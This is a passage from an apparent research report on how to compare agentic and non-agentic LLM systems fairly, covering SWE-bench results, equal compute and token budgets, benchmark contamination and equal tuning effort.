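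The result is very different for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in Anthropic's October 2024 version. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 50.8 per cent in an Agentless-type pipeline and at 49.0 per cent in a single attempt as an agent. This gap of 9 tasks out of 500 is a tie, because at scores near 50 per cent each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of tasks alone. But here the pipeline did select its answer, with 40 patches and 40 tests per task, while the agent submitted its only attempt. The tie can be read as a good result for the agent, which had only one try, or for the pipeline, which had no autonomy.

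### Kimi-Dev and the meaning of an equal attempt

Yang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained one model for both roles. They started from Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, mostly from repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Next they trained it on examples of reasoning by another model, DeepSeek-R1. They finished with RL, in which a patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise.

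In the pipeline, the resulting model, Kimi-Dev, writes patches and also writes tests that should fail on the faulty code and pass on repaired code. A script runs every patch against every usable test and submits the patch with the highest score.

To turn the model into an agent, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent at work. The trajectories were already public, and their creators had collected them by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The finished agent could take up to 100 turns per task. On SWE-bench Verified, the two versions compare as follows:

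| What each side receives | Pipeline, % | Agent, % | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: one patch and one test. Agent: one attempt | 48.0 | 48.6 | A tie, 3 tasks apart |
| Pipeline: 40 patches and 40 tests. Agent: one attempt | 60.4 | 48.6 | Pipeline ahead by 11.8 points |
| Pipeline: 30 attempts. Agent: 10 attempts. The benchmark's tests pick the winner | 73.8 | 74.0 | A tie, with a third as many attempts by the agent |

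The last row uses pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Yang and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the agentic framework has the higher potential. Nobody could obtain the scores in practice, because picking the right attempt requires the benchmark's hidden tests. Still, pass@k indicates how many bugs a system can repair, whether or not it can identify which attempt worked.

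An "attempt" is also a poor unit for comparing compute. A pipeline attempt at a patch takes two model calls, one to find the files and one to write the edit, so thirty attempts take 60 calls. Ten agent attempts can take up to 1,000 turns, so the agent may make many more model calls despite using a third as many attempts. Calls also differ in length, and a pipeline call may contain pages of reasoning, so the token is probably the fairest of these units. Several studies hold tokens equal, with mixed results. Public rankings mostly don't help because, as Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) complain in *SWE-Effi*, they report accuracy and ignore the resources used to achieve it.

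The middle row has a similar difficulty. The pipeline searches widely, with forty patches and forty tests, so it would naturally beat an agent that gets one chance. A fairer experiment would run the agent forty times and use the same tests to choose among its patches. The agent's pass@10 of 74.0 per cent suggests that this could raise its score a lot, though how much of that gain real tests would capture is a guess. For the pipeline, perfect selection among 30 patches would have given 73.8 per cent, while selection among 40 by the model's own tests gave 60.4 per cent.

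Comparing the two at equal training raises the same accounting problem as shared pretraining, because the agent and the pipeline both depended on the earlier training stage. That stage used 150 billion tokens, while the agent trajectories came to about 0.4 billion, less than a three-hundredth as many. If the earlier stage is counted only toward the pipeline, an agent with almost no training matched a heavily trained pipeline, at least at one attempt each.

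### How pipeline training helped the agent

Kimi-Dev provides a rare measurement of this spillover. Yang and colleagues took the model at four stages: the original Qwen, after training on the 150 billion tokens, after the reasoning examples, and after the final RL stage. They then fine-tuned each version on increasing numbers of agent trajectories and tested it as an agent.

The original model reached its best single-attempt score after about 400 million tokens of trajectories. The final model matched that score with about 8 million. The original model gained little from sessions longer than about 50 turns, while the final model was still improving after 70. In the earlier example with designs A and N, this corresponds to spending on N that raised A's score and also increased the gain from each additional dollar spent on A.

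However, anyone who starts from the original Qwen and wants only an agent would have to train on 150 billion tokens, and then do RL, to save about 400 million tokens. The saving matters to a laboratory that has already trained for the pipeline or that wants both systems.

It is also unclear how much the pipeline training itself helped, because the 150 billion tokens were not all pipeline data. About 50 billion were finished repairs in the Agentless format. Another 20 billion were sequences of developers' changes with their messages, which Yang and colleagues say closely resemble an agent's alternation of reasoning and action. The rest was synthetic, and half of it consisted of simulated agent sessions, about 10 billion tokens that the model saw four times. These sessions therefore made up about 40 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the total.

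Much of the benefit seems to come from the stage with this mixture. After fine-tuning on 200 agent trajectories, the model from that stage performed about as well as the models from the two later stages. RL gives cleaner evidence that skill at writing a correct patch carries over to agentic work, since it rewarded only single patches and tests, and the model after RL was the best starting point for agent fine-tuning in nearly every setting. Without any agent fine-tuning, however, that model did worse than the one just before RL, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's format.

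Both sides of the comparison relied on models that other companies paid to train. The reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's model and the agent trajectories from Anthropic's, so a comparison of Moonshot's spending alone would miss those training costs.

Spillover in the opposite direction, from agent training to direct answers, looks weaker in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026). The paper tests SWE-agent-LM, a model fine-tuned for agent work, on writing a missing method in the web framework Django. Without a scaffold, the 32-billion-parameter version did no better than the raw model. This task differs from bug repair, so the result may reflect the change of task more than the change from agentic to direct use.

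The same experiment also shows how an agent can use computing to find information that a prompt could have supplied. Given the relevant file, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 66.6 without a scaffold. As an agent, it had to find the file contents itself, and scored 39.6 with ten steps and 63.5 with seventy-five. The 7-billion version did better as an agent, scoring 24.5 with ten steps and 5.9 without a scaffold. An experimenter with only the small model would have concluded that the scaffold helped a great deal.

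### Putting the whole project in the prompt

If an agent's search only recovers what is already in the files, a model that can read all the files at once shouldn't need to search. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan et al., 2025) tested this with Google's Gemini models, which accept one or two million tokens of input. A script removes comments, documentation and tests from the project and puts the remaining code into a single prompt, with instructions to restate the relevant code, reason step by step and write a patch. If the code is still too long, the model first ranks the files by relevance, and the script includes as many of the top-ranked files as fit. The script collects eight patches and chooses among them with tests, as Agentless does.

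Jiang and colleagues call this an agent, but the model uses no tools and has no say in what happens next, so it is non-agentic in the sense used here. They compared it on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless and with CodeAct, an agent from the open-source project OpenHands. Scores are percentages:

| Model | Agentless pipeline | CodeAct agent | Project in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2 | 30.0 | – |
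| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0 | 18.8 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2 | 58.0 | 48.6, with Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing the files |

A non-agentic method leads on three models, but the agent leads by more than nine points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If autonomy had a fixed value, we would expect the same approach to lead on every model. Part of the reason may be that some models were trained more on agentic tasks than others. If so, the last row partly reflects Anthropic's spending on training.

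The Gemini 1.5 Pro row also depends on a repair to Agentless, with no comparable repair to CodeAct. When Jiang and colleagues first moved Agentless to that model, it scored only 11.0 per cent because small errors in reading the model's output built up from step to step. After they repaired the pipeline, it scored 32.0 per cent. CodeAct, the agent, led by almost 8 points before the repair and trailed by 13 afterwards. Agentless gained 21 points, nearly as many as separated the two o3-mini scores.

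Cost changes the comparison again. Jiang and colleagues report average costs per task of $0.25 for the Agentless pipeline, $0.87 for the CodeAct agent and $2.60 for the long prompt. For the price of one long-prompt repair, a user could run the agent about three times or the pipeline ten times. Repeated questions about the same code would cost less, at about $0.73 each, because the provider can store the processed prompt. The benchmark's tasks save less this way because they use slightly different versions of each project.

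The choice of agent may matter more than any of these differences. Yang and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3 per cent in Google's in-house agent framework, almost 14 points above its CodeAct score. The long prompt scores 4 points above CodeAct but nearly 10 points below the in-house agent. However, the in-house score may come from a different release of the model.

*ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source systems that all run GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. The best repairs 147 of the 300 tasks, about 50% more than Agentless did in 2024, and the five together repair 184. The paper attributes the 37 extra tasks to differences in scaffolds. Some of them must be luck, though, because a single system also repairs new tasks when it runs again. Agentless alone produced correct patches for 126 tasks but submitted them for only 96. Still, the five-system result shows that two designs with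 equal totals may repair different tasks, so a user could gain by running both.

### What remains after the benchmark's retirement

Simple agents had improved a great deal by late 2025. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent built partly by members of the team behind Agentless. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model a command line and little else. On SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent scored 74.2 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro at $0.46 per task. With the small model GPT-5 mini it scored 59.8 per cent at $0.04, almost level with Kimi-Dev's pipeline using 40 patches and 40 tests. Letting the agent also write its own tools as it worked raised the two scores to 77.4 and 63.0 per cent.

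The 2024 case for pipelines rested on their simplicity and low cost, but this agent is also simple and cheap. That doesn't show that agents were the better design all along, because the LLMs had changed, and companies had been training them for exactly this kind of loop. The original objection to agents was that models got lost over many turns, and this training may well have fixed the problem. If so, agents really did improve, but through additional spending, which is the confounder the comparison was meant to avoid. Running Agentless on Gemini 3 Pro would help, but the pipeline would then be using a model trained for agents.

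In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The news site The Decoder covered the decision in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

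Faulty tests have a limited effect on a comparison between two designs that use the same model. If neither design can pass them, they lower both scores and shrink the gap, but they don't change which design leads. In the middle row of the table above, Kimi-Dev's pipeline led its agent by 59 tasks, which is 11.8 percentage points out of 500 tasks and would be 14.1 points out of the 418 that remain after removing those with faulty tests.

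Prior exposure to the tasks is a worse problem, and using the same model on both sides doesn't cancel it. A model that remembers which file the developers changed doesn't need to search for it. The commercial agents beat Agentless at search, so memory could hide part of the agent's advantage. It could also help a system that samples 40 patches, which gets more chances to recall the right one. Yang and colleagues removed every project in the benchmark from their training data, but this could not remove anything that Qwen had already learned. Newer models' scores are probably the most affected, because the tasks and their solutions had been public for longer when those models were trained.

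The tasks in SWE-bench also favour non-agentic designs. Jiang and colleagues chose the benchmark partly because everything needed for the repair is in the files at the start. An agent that looks after a running server has to act to get information that no prompt could contain in advance. A tie on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that agentic and non-agentic designs would tie on other kinds of task.

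Later benchmarks have better tests but mostly compare agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) runs three models in three agent scaffolds each, on 642 tasks with a limit of 50 minutes. The best and worst scaffolds differ by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold seems to matter less for the stronger models, but they solve at least 95 per cent of the tasks in any scaffold, which leaves little room for a difference. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solves between 41 and 45 and Inkling between 21 and 32. Every scaffold is an agent, so the results don't show how a fixed pipeline would do with the same models.

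## Giving both systems the same computing budget

The demand that tests of agents control for cost comes largely from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. They re-ran three coding agents, LDB, Reflexion and LATS, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each agent has a model write a program, then runs it on the example tests in the problem statement. If a test fails, LDB debugs the program, Reflexion has the model explain its mistake before the next try, and LATS explores alternative versions.

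Kapoor and colleagues compare these agents with much simpler methods. "Retry" calls the model again, up to five times, until the example tests pass. "Warming" does the same but raises the model's temperature setting with each new try, which makes the output more random. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after a failure. None of the three methods gives the model feedback on which test it failed, so all three are fixed pipelines as this report uses the term.

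The best agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 per cent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. On these problems, feeding the failure back to the model had no measurable benefit over simply trying again. There was little room for improvement, since Reflexion's published score was already 91 per cent, which left about 15 problems unsolved. Kapoor and colleagues say that debugging and reflection may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

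An AI system can become more accurate simply by making more attempts. AlphaCode, an earlier program-writing system, went from almost 0 per cent on its first try to over 15 per cent with 1,000 tries and over 30 per cent with a million. A ranking that ignores cost therefore favours systems that make more attempts.

### What "the same compute" can mean

Researchers who accept this still have to choose a unit, and the units can give very different answers.

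| What the researcher holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Steps or attempts | The length of each one |
| Tokens requested, as an upper limit | How much of the limit each system uses |
| Tokens used | The size of the model, and the mix of reading and writing |
| Arithmetic operations | Waiting time, and the cost of running tools |
| Dollars | Prices, discounts and the provider's economies of scale |
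| Time | Server load, and how many calls run in parallel |

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave every run of a basic agent the same step limit, but let six multi-agent systems call that agent as often as their designs required. Across ten benchmarks, the systems averaged between about 7,700 and 103,000 tokens per task. ChatEval used the most, 4.34 times as many as the basic agent alone, and was 1.7 points less accurate. EvoAgent used 1.27 times as many and was 3 points more accurate, so some of its gain may be due to the extra tokens.

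Counting tokens is better, but it gives equal weight to the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. An agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. Suppose the first prompt is 2,000 tokens and each turn adds 1,000. Over 20 turns the model reads 230,000 tokens, although the finished conversation is only 22,000. If the provider stores text it has already processed, it has to process perhaps a tenth of those 230,000 tokens.

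Each token also takes more computation on a larger model. A common approximation is two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so 1,000 tokens take about 16 trillion operations on a model with 8 billion parameters and 140 trillion on one with 70 billion. The number of operations doesn't determine the price. Kapoor and colleagues report that in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two use about the same number of parameters per token.

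Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparing systems by dollar cost when a company is choosing a product. For scientific questions about designs, they prefer a measure such as training compute, because prices fall over time and large developers pay less. Whether agentic designs are better is a question of this second kind, but most comparisons of agents report only the tokens or dollars spent running them and leave out training compute.

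### Equal thinking budgets

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same budget of "thinking" tokens, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Their questions require several linked facts, such as who a person is, where that person was born, and something about that town. The single agent gets the question and the whole budget in one call. In the main multi-agent system, called sequential, a planner splits the question into steps, workers carry out the steps in order, each with an equal share of the budget, and an aggregator writes the answer.

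Neither side has tools, so neither can look anything up. The "single agent" is what this report calls an ordinary non-agentic call, and the sequential system is close to a fixed pipeline, except that the model writes the plan. The study therefore compares ways of organising model calls, and is more useful for learning how to match budgets than for learning whether agency helps.

These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES, one of the two question sets. The last two columns give the estimated length of the model's visible reasoning.

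| Thinking tokens requested | Single call, % correct | Sequential, % correct | Single call, visible tokens | Sequential, visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 46.2 | 197 | 753 |
| 500 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 316 | 564 |
| 1,000 | 55.1 | 50.7 | 363 | 654 |
| 2,000 | 53.2 | 52.6 | 397 | 744 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 393 | 813 |

In the first three columns, splitting the work appears to help when computing is scarce and hurt when it is plentiful. But Google's documentation describes the requested budget as a guide, and the model can exceed it. At a request of 100 tokens, Google's counter reported 73 thinking tokens for the sequential system, but the visible reasoning came to about 753, nearly four times as much as in the single call. Most of that text was therefore not counted toward the budget.

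The sequential system loses its lead when the two systems are matched on visible text. With a request of 500 tokens, the single call wrote about 316 visible tokens and scored 48.7 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for the sequential system, which wrote 753.

With the study's open models, the limit held and both systems used almost exactly 100 tokens. At that budget, the sequential system led by 0.7 to 3.4 points with these models, compared with almost 13 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash on FRAMES and over 28 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the large early lead therefore looks like an error in counting tokens.

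At high budgets the counter erred in the other direction. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a requested budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the other question set, the counter reported 1,687 tokens for the single call, but only about 359 were visible. The provider may be counting reasoning that it doesn't show. Tran and Kiela conclude that nobody outside the company can match actual use on these models, so they match the requested budget instead, the only quantity they control.

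Two systems with the same token limit can use very different amounts of computing, even when the tokens are counted correctly. With 10,000 tokens allowed on the FRAMES benchmark, the open model Qwen3 used about 1,300 in a single call. It used about 5,600 in an "ensemble", where several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. Both scored 26.3 per cent. If we compared only the limits, this would look like a tie at equal budgets, although the ensemble used more than four times as many tokens.

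### A theorem about splitting work, and what acting changes

Tran and Kiela also have a theoretical argument for the single call. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single call's context, and M the messages that workers pass to each other. The workers compute M from C, so M can't contain anything about the answer that was not already in C:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds because anyone who can guess Y from M could also start from C, work out M in the same way, and make the same guess. The best possible guesser with C is therefore wrong no more often than the best possible guesser with M.

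The theorem applies to ideal guessers, but real models overlook things in a long text. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in Qwen3's reasoning at random before it answered. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens, the single call scored 24.3 per cent and the sequential system 21.7 per cent. When they replaced 70 per cent, the sequential system did better, with 22.5 per cent against 20.0 per cent for the single call.

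For the question of agency, a more important limit is that the theorem assumes no new information arrives. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message has an observation, O, that nobody could have computed from C. The inequality then favours the agent:

I(Y; C, O) ≥ I(Y; C)

So the argument against splitting work among several models is no reason to expect acting to be useless. It also suggests a fair control: give the non-agentic system the same O. This is easy when O is an existing file that a script can paste into the prompt, but much harder when O depends on what the agent did three steps earlier.

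Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, distinguish agentic from non-agentic tasks in a similar way. They call a task agentic if it requires sustained interaction with an environment, gathering information when only part of the situation is visible, and changing strategy in response to feedback. HumanEval is non-agentic by this standard. They count SWE-bench Verified as agentic, although Agentless repairs many of its bugs without showing the model any feedback.

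One experiment tested 260 combinations of model, task and architecture, giving each architecture the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Teams of agents did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis that divides easily into parts, but 70.0 per cent worse on planning where each step depends on the last. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task set. Every system tested was an agent, so the experiment can't measure how agents compare with non-agentic systems. It shows that averaging results across tasks at equal compute can hide large effects in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect comparisons between agents and single model calls to avoid this problem.

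### An agent against a single call

*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) compared an agent directly with a single LLM call. The task was to read a description of a factory or warehouse and write a program that finds the best schedule. The program had to use IBM's CP Optimizer, specialised software whose commands models often get wrong. Each method had 54 runs, three for each combination of six problems and three LLMs. A run counted as correct only if the program worked as written and found the reference schedule's value.

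The direct method made one call without tools. The single agent could search the software's documentation before it wrote the program. In the two-agent version, a model without tools first wrote a mathematical description of the problem, and an agent with access to the documentation then turned that description into code.

| Method | Correct as written, % | Correct after repair of coding errors, % | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
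|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 14.8 | 68.5 | about 12,000 | 142 |
| Single agent | 33.3 | 77.8 | 440,000 | 258 |
| Two agents | 59.3 | 77.8 | 730,000 | 370 |

The single agent more than doubled the direct call's success rate, but used about 37 times as many tokens. It took less than twice as long, because 96 per cent of its tokens were input that the loop kept resending. It wrote only about 17,000 tokens, against roughly 10,000 for the direct call. If output tokens cost eight times as much as input tokens, the agent would cost about seven times as much as the direct call. With a large discount for text that the provider has already processed, it might cost only two or three times as much. An evaluator could therefore accurately report a ratio from less than two to about 37, depending on whether they compared time, money or tokens.

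The direct call also had no documentation, so the comparison mixes the effect of autonomy with the effect of having a manual. The whole manual is about 77,000 tokens, so a researcher could paste it into a single prompt and the call would still use only about a fifth of the agent's tokens. Most of the agents' advantage was in coding rather than in formulating the problem, and coding is where a manual should help. Without testing a direct call that includes the manual, nobody can tell how much of the gain required a model that chooses its own searches.

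The larger budget could also be used to repeat the direct call, as in the HumanEval baselines. With as many tokens as the agent used, the model could write 37 programs this way. In nine tries per problem, it wrote at least one correct program for four of the six problems. A script could discard the programs that crash, but it might still keep one that runs and gives a wrong schedule.

The design also limited the agents. They could read documentation but could not run the programs they wrote and fix the errors, which is the main thing a coding agent normally does. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues deliberately excluded repair to measure the first attempt alone, so the result may understate what an agent can do with a larger budget.

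Moving from one agent to two added 26 points, more than the 18.5 points between the direct call and the single agent. The change introduced a step that people had fixed in advance, which used under 2 per cent of the tokens. The best system in the study was therefore part pipeline and part agent.

*When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) found a much smaller difference on a language task. Scholars of classical texts often need to match each short segment of an original to the corresponding words in an undivided translation. Metzger tested one LLM on this task with 452 texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan, both in a single call and as an agent that could check its own work. Both methods recovered 93 to 94 per cent of the matches made by human editors. The agent led by 0.5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 1.17.

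The agent was more reliable in other ways. It returned output in the required form for all 452 texts, and the single call for 437. A panel of LLM judges that were not told which system had produced which answer found defects in 0.7 per cent of the agent's segments and 1.4 per cent of the single call's. But a program can detect output in the wrong form, so a user could probably fix most of the single call's 15 format failures by calling the model again, which would add only about 3 per cent to the number of calls.

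The results were clearer on long documents. On ten discourses with translators' notes and other clutter, the single call recovered 71 per cent of the matches and the agent 84 per cent, which rose to 92 per cent when another model reviewed the agent's work. When Metzger cut the documents and gave every method the same pieces, they all reached 93 per cent. The agent's advantage therefore seems to have come from handling length, which a pipeline can also do if the documents are cut in the right places. However, Metzger found those places using the human reference, which a real user wouldn't have.

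### Matching tokens before seeing the results

A researcher who matches budgets after seeing the scores can choose the budget unit that favors the system they prefer. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) guarded against this by fixing the comparison in advance. The task was to work out the value added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales, with five runs for each sale. One system was a single agent that chose its own order of work. In the other, two workers with tools each handled part of the case, and ordinary code determined the order.

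In the main experiment, the two-worker system scored 83.0 per cent with about 14,600 tokens per case, and the lone agent scored 75.5 per cent with about 11,900. Before looking at these results, Santos had chosen the two-worker system for a second comparison, in which the lone agent would get a budget within 10 per cent of the two-worker system's. After recording the choice of test and the rule for interpreting it, Santos used eight separate practice cases to design a longer prompt for the lone agent, with worked examples and more room for notes.

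With the longer prompt, the single agent used about 13,200 tokens, 9.3 per cent fewer than the other system, and scored 76.5 per cent. It was still 6.5 points behind, but the confidence interval ran from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. Under the rule set in advance, Santos had to report that the original difference might be due to the token budget. The extra tokens had raised the single agent's score by only one point, which is slight evidence against that explanation. If the difference stayed the same, roughly 80 cases would probably be enough for the interval to exclude zero.

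This comparison tests only part of agency. Both systems are agents in the sense that they use tools and react to results, but only the lone agent chose the order of the steps, and that freedom brought no visible advantage here. The systems also differed in how they repaired mistakes, since the two-worker system could redo one faulty step while the lone agent had to redo the entire case.

How Santos used the extra tokens also matters. A longer prompt is only one way to use a larger budget, and an agent might gain more from checking its answer or making several attempts. Giving both systems the same number of tokens is a fair test only if each system uses them in the way that helps it most, and finding that way takes some work.

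### The training already inside the model

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that they equalise only the computing used when the systems run. If a model was trained for months to use tools, that training helps it in every agentic test but isn't counted in the budget. The model may also have been trained to reason well in a single answer, which helps the non-agentic system. The o3-mini and Kimi-Dev results on SWE-bench had this problem, and more careful token counts wouldn't have solved it.

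A fairer test would start with two copies of one base model that has not been trained for either role. Researchers would use RL to train one copy to work as an agent and the other to give single answers or perform a step in a fixed pipeline. Both copies would train on the same tasks with the same number of arithmetic operations. Researchers would then test them at several inference budgets, giving both the same budget each time.

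In training, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a budget of 10²² operations therefore covers about 39 billion tokens. If an agent's session takes 50,000 tokens and a non-agentic system's answer takes 5,000, that is enough for about 780,000 sessions or 7.8 million answers. With one reward per session or answer, the agent gets a tenth as many rewards to learn from. To learn as much overall, it would have to learn much more from each session than the non-agentic system learns from each answer.

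Counting operations still leaves out part of the cost of running an agent. Its tools also need hardware, and expensive chips may sit idle while a test suite finishes. A careful study would report tool time and idle time separately, or include them in the agent's cost at market price.

The number of times people will use the system matters as well. If training costs T and each use costs u, then n uses cost

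total = T + n · u

In a small example that involved no training, Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts for a question-answering task. The new prompts cut the cost per question by 53 per cent for one model and 41 per cent for another, at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. Similarly, a design that costs more to train but less to run can lose a comparison at a thousand uses and win it at a million, so a study has to state how much use it assumes.

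Researchers should also run each trained copy in the other's role. If the copy trained as an agent also gave better single answers, agentic training would be a better way to teach a model, and non-agentic systems would benefit from it too. If each copy did better only in its own role, the choice would depend on the tasks. Running an untrained copy in both roles would show how much the software around the model contributes by itself.

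Researchers would need to choose the base model carefully, because its training data may already contain records of agents at work, as Kimi-Dev's did. A base model from before such records became common would avoid most of the problem, but it would also be weaker, and agentic training may work poorly on a model that rarely succeeds at its tasks. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with several training budgets, since the design that performs better at one budget could perform worse at another.

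## Giving both designs the same research effort

A comparison between two designs is unfair, even with equal computing, if one has had far more work. Researchers have to choose how fast each model learns, clean its data, write its prompts, build its tools and find out why a run failed. A design that has had five years of such work will often beat one that has had five weeks, even if their final training runs use the same amount of computing. An effort-matched comparison tries to give both designs the same amount of this work.

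Tuning is the kind of research effort whose effect researchers have measured best. Every learning system has settings, called hyperparameters, that people fix before training starts. One is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Good values are hard to predict, so researchers tune these settings by training the model repeatedly with different values and keeping the best result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the rule that a baseline should get at least as much care and compute in tuning as the new method. Machine learning researchers have long documented the effects of breaking this rule.

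### Older designs that needed tuning

In 2017 the standard network for modelling language was the LSTM, a design from 1997. Two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a network found by automated search, had beaten it in published results. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned all three with the same automatic tuner. The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, for networks of 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

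| Design | Best earlier published score | Score after the new tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Its lead over NAS was small, though larger than the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues consider a reliable difference. The LSTM also led on a second collection of text. On a third, it tied with the RHN, and NAS was slightly behind.

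The RHN gained only about 3 points, compared with almost 11 for the LSTM. Melis and colleagues think the RHN's inventors had probably tuned it more already, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. When a paper introduces a new model, the less-tuned side is therefore often the baseline, even if the baseline is popular. In papers that introduce an agent, the baseline is usually a single model call or a simple pipeline. Cheap retry methods matched elaborate agents on HumanEval, which suggests that such baselines can be too weak.

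*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. Each variant was tested with 100 random combinations of settings on four sets of images. Most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and a "bad" variant with a lot of tuning could beat a "good" one with little.

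Some differences between the variants remained after equal tuning, but which variant did best depended on the images. On photographs of faces, the variants' best scores ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, where lower is better. WGAN GP scored best on the faces but worst of the seven on handwritten digits.

### Expected performance by number of trials

If the winner depends on the amount of tuning, a single score for each design hides the most useful information. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a curve instead. For each number of trials n, the curve gives the expected score of the best result among n random choices of settings:

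expected best = E[max(V₁, …, Vₙ)]

Here V₁ is the score from the first trial, V₂ the score from the second, and so on. The best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which for independent trials has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. This gives

expected best = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all possible scores v. Researchers can estimate these probabilities from trials they have already run, so the curve needs no extra computing.

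Take an invented example. Half of all settings for a non-agentic design give a score of 48 and the other half give 52. For an agent, one setting in ten gives 60 and the rest give 40, perhaps because the agent gets stuck in loops unless its prompt and tools fit together. The expected best scores are then

Non-agentic: 52 − 4 · 0.5ⁿ

Agentic: 60 − 20 · 0.9ⁿ

| Trials for each design | Non-agentic | Agentic |
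|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 51.9 | 48.2 |
| 8 | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| 9 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| 20 | 52.0 | 57.6 |

Researchers who try each design five times will probably prefer the non-agentic one, while those who try each twenty times will probably prefer the agent. Both comparisons are fair in the sense that each design gets the same number of tries.

Two designs given the same number of trials can use very different amounts of time. Dodge and colleagues found an example in two programs that judge how positive a film review is. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network had the higher one with more. But training the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card, while training the regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the regression could have had 250 trials in the time the network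 needed for ten.

The same curve can give a rough estimate of unreported effort. Dodge and colleagues randomly tuned BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, and needed 55 trials and 18 days on a graphics card for its expected score to reach the published one. BiDAF's inventors reported no such search, but they presumably did a lot of tuning, had good intuition, or both. Dodge and colleagues also sampled 50 language-processing papers from 2018 and found that only 10 per cent stated the number of trials.

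Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low. The formula treats trials as draws with replacement from the recorded ones. With ten recorded trials, ten such draws miss the best one about 35 per cent of the time, even though actually running those ten trials would have found it. Tang and colleagues derive an unbiased version. The correction matters most when the number of trials on the curve is close to the number actually run.

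A comparison with unequal budgets can still be informative if the design with the smaller budget wins because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, giving that design a larger budget won't change the result. If a non-agentic system developed on a small budget beat a heavily engineered agent, that would be good evidence of its merit on that task. The usual result, a win for the better-funded agent, doesn't show which design is better.

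### How equal tuning shrank the speed-ups of optimizers

A more recent example comes from LLM optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters after each batch of training data. AdamW has long been the standard, and inventors of alternatives have mostly claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives against AdamW after tuning all of them.

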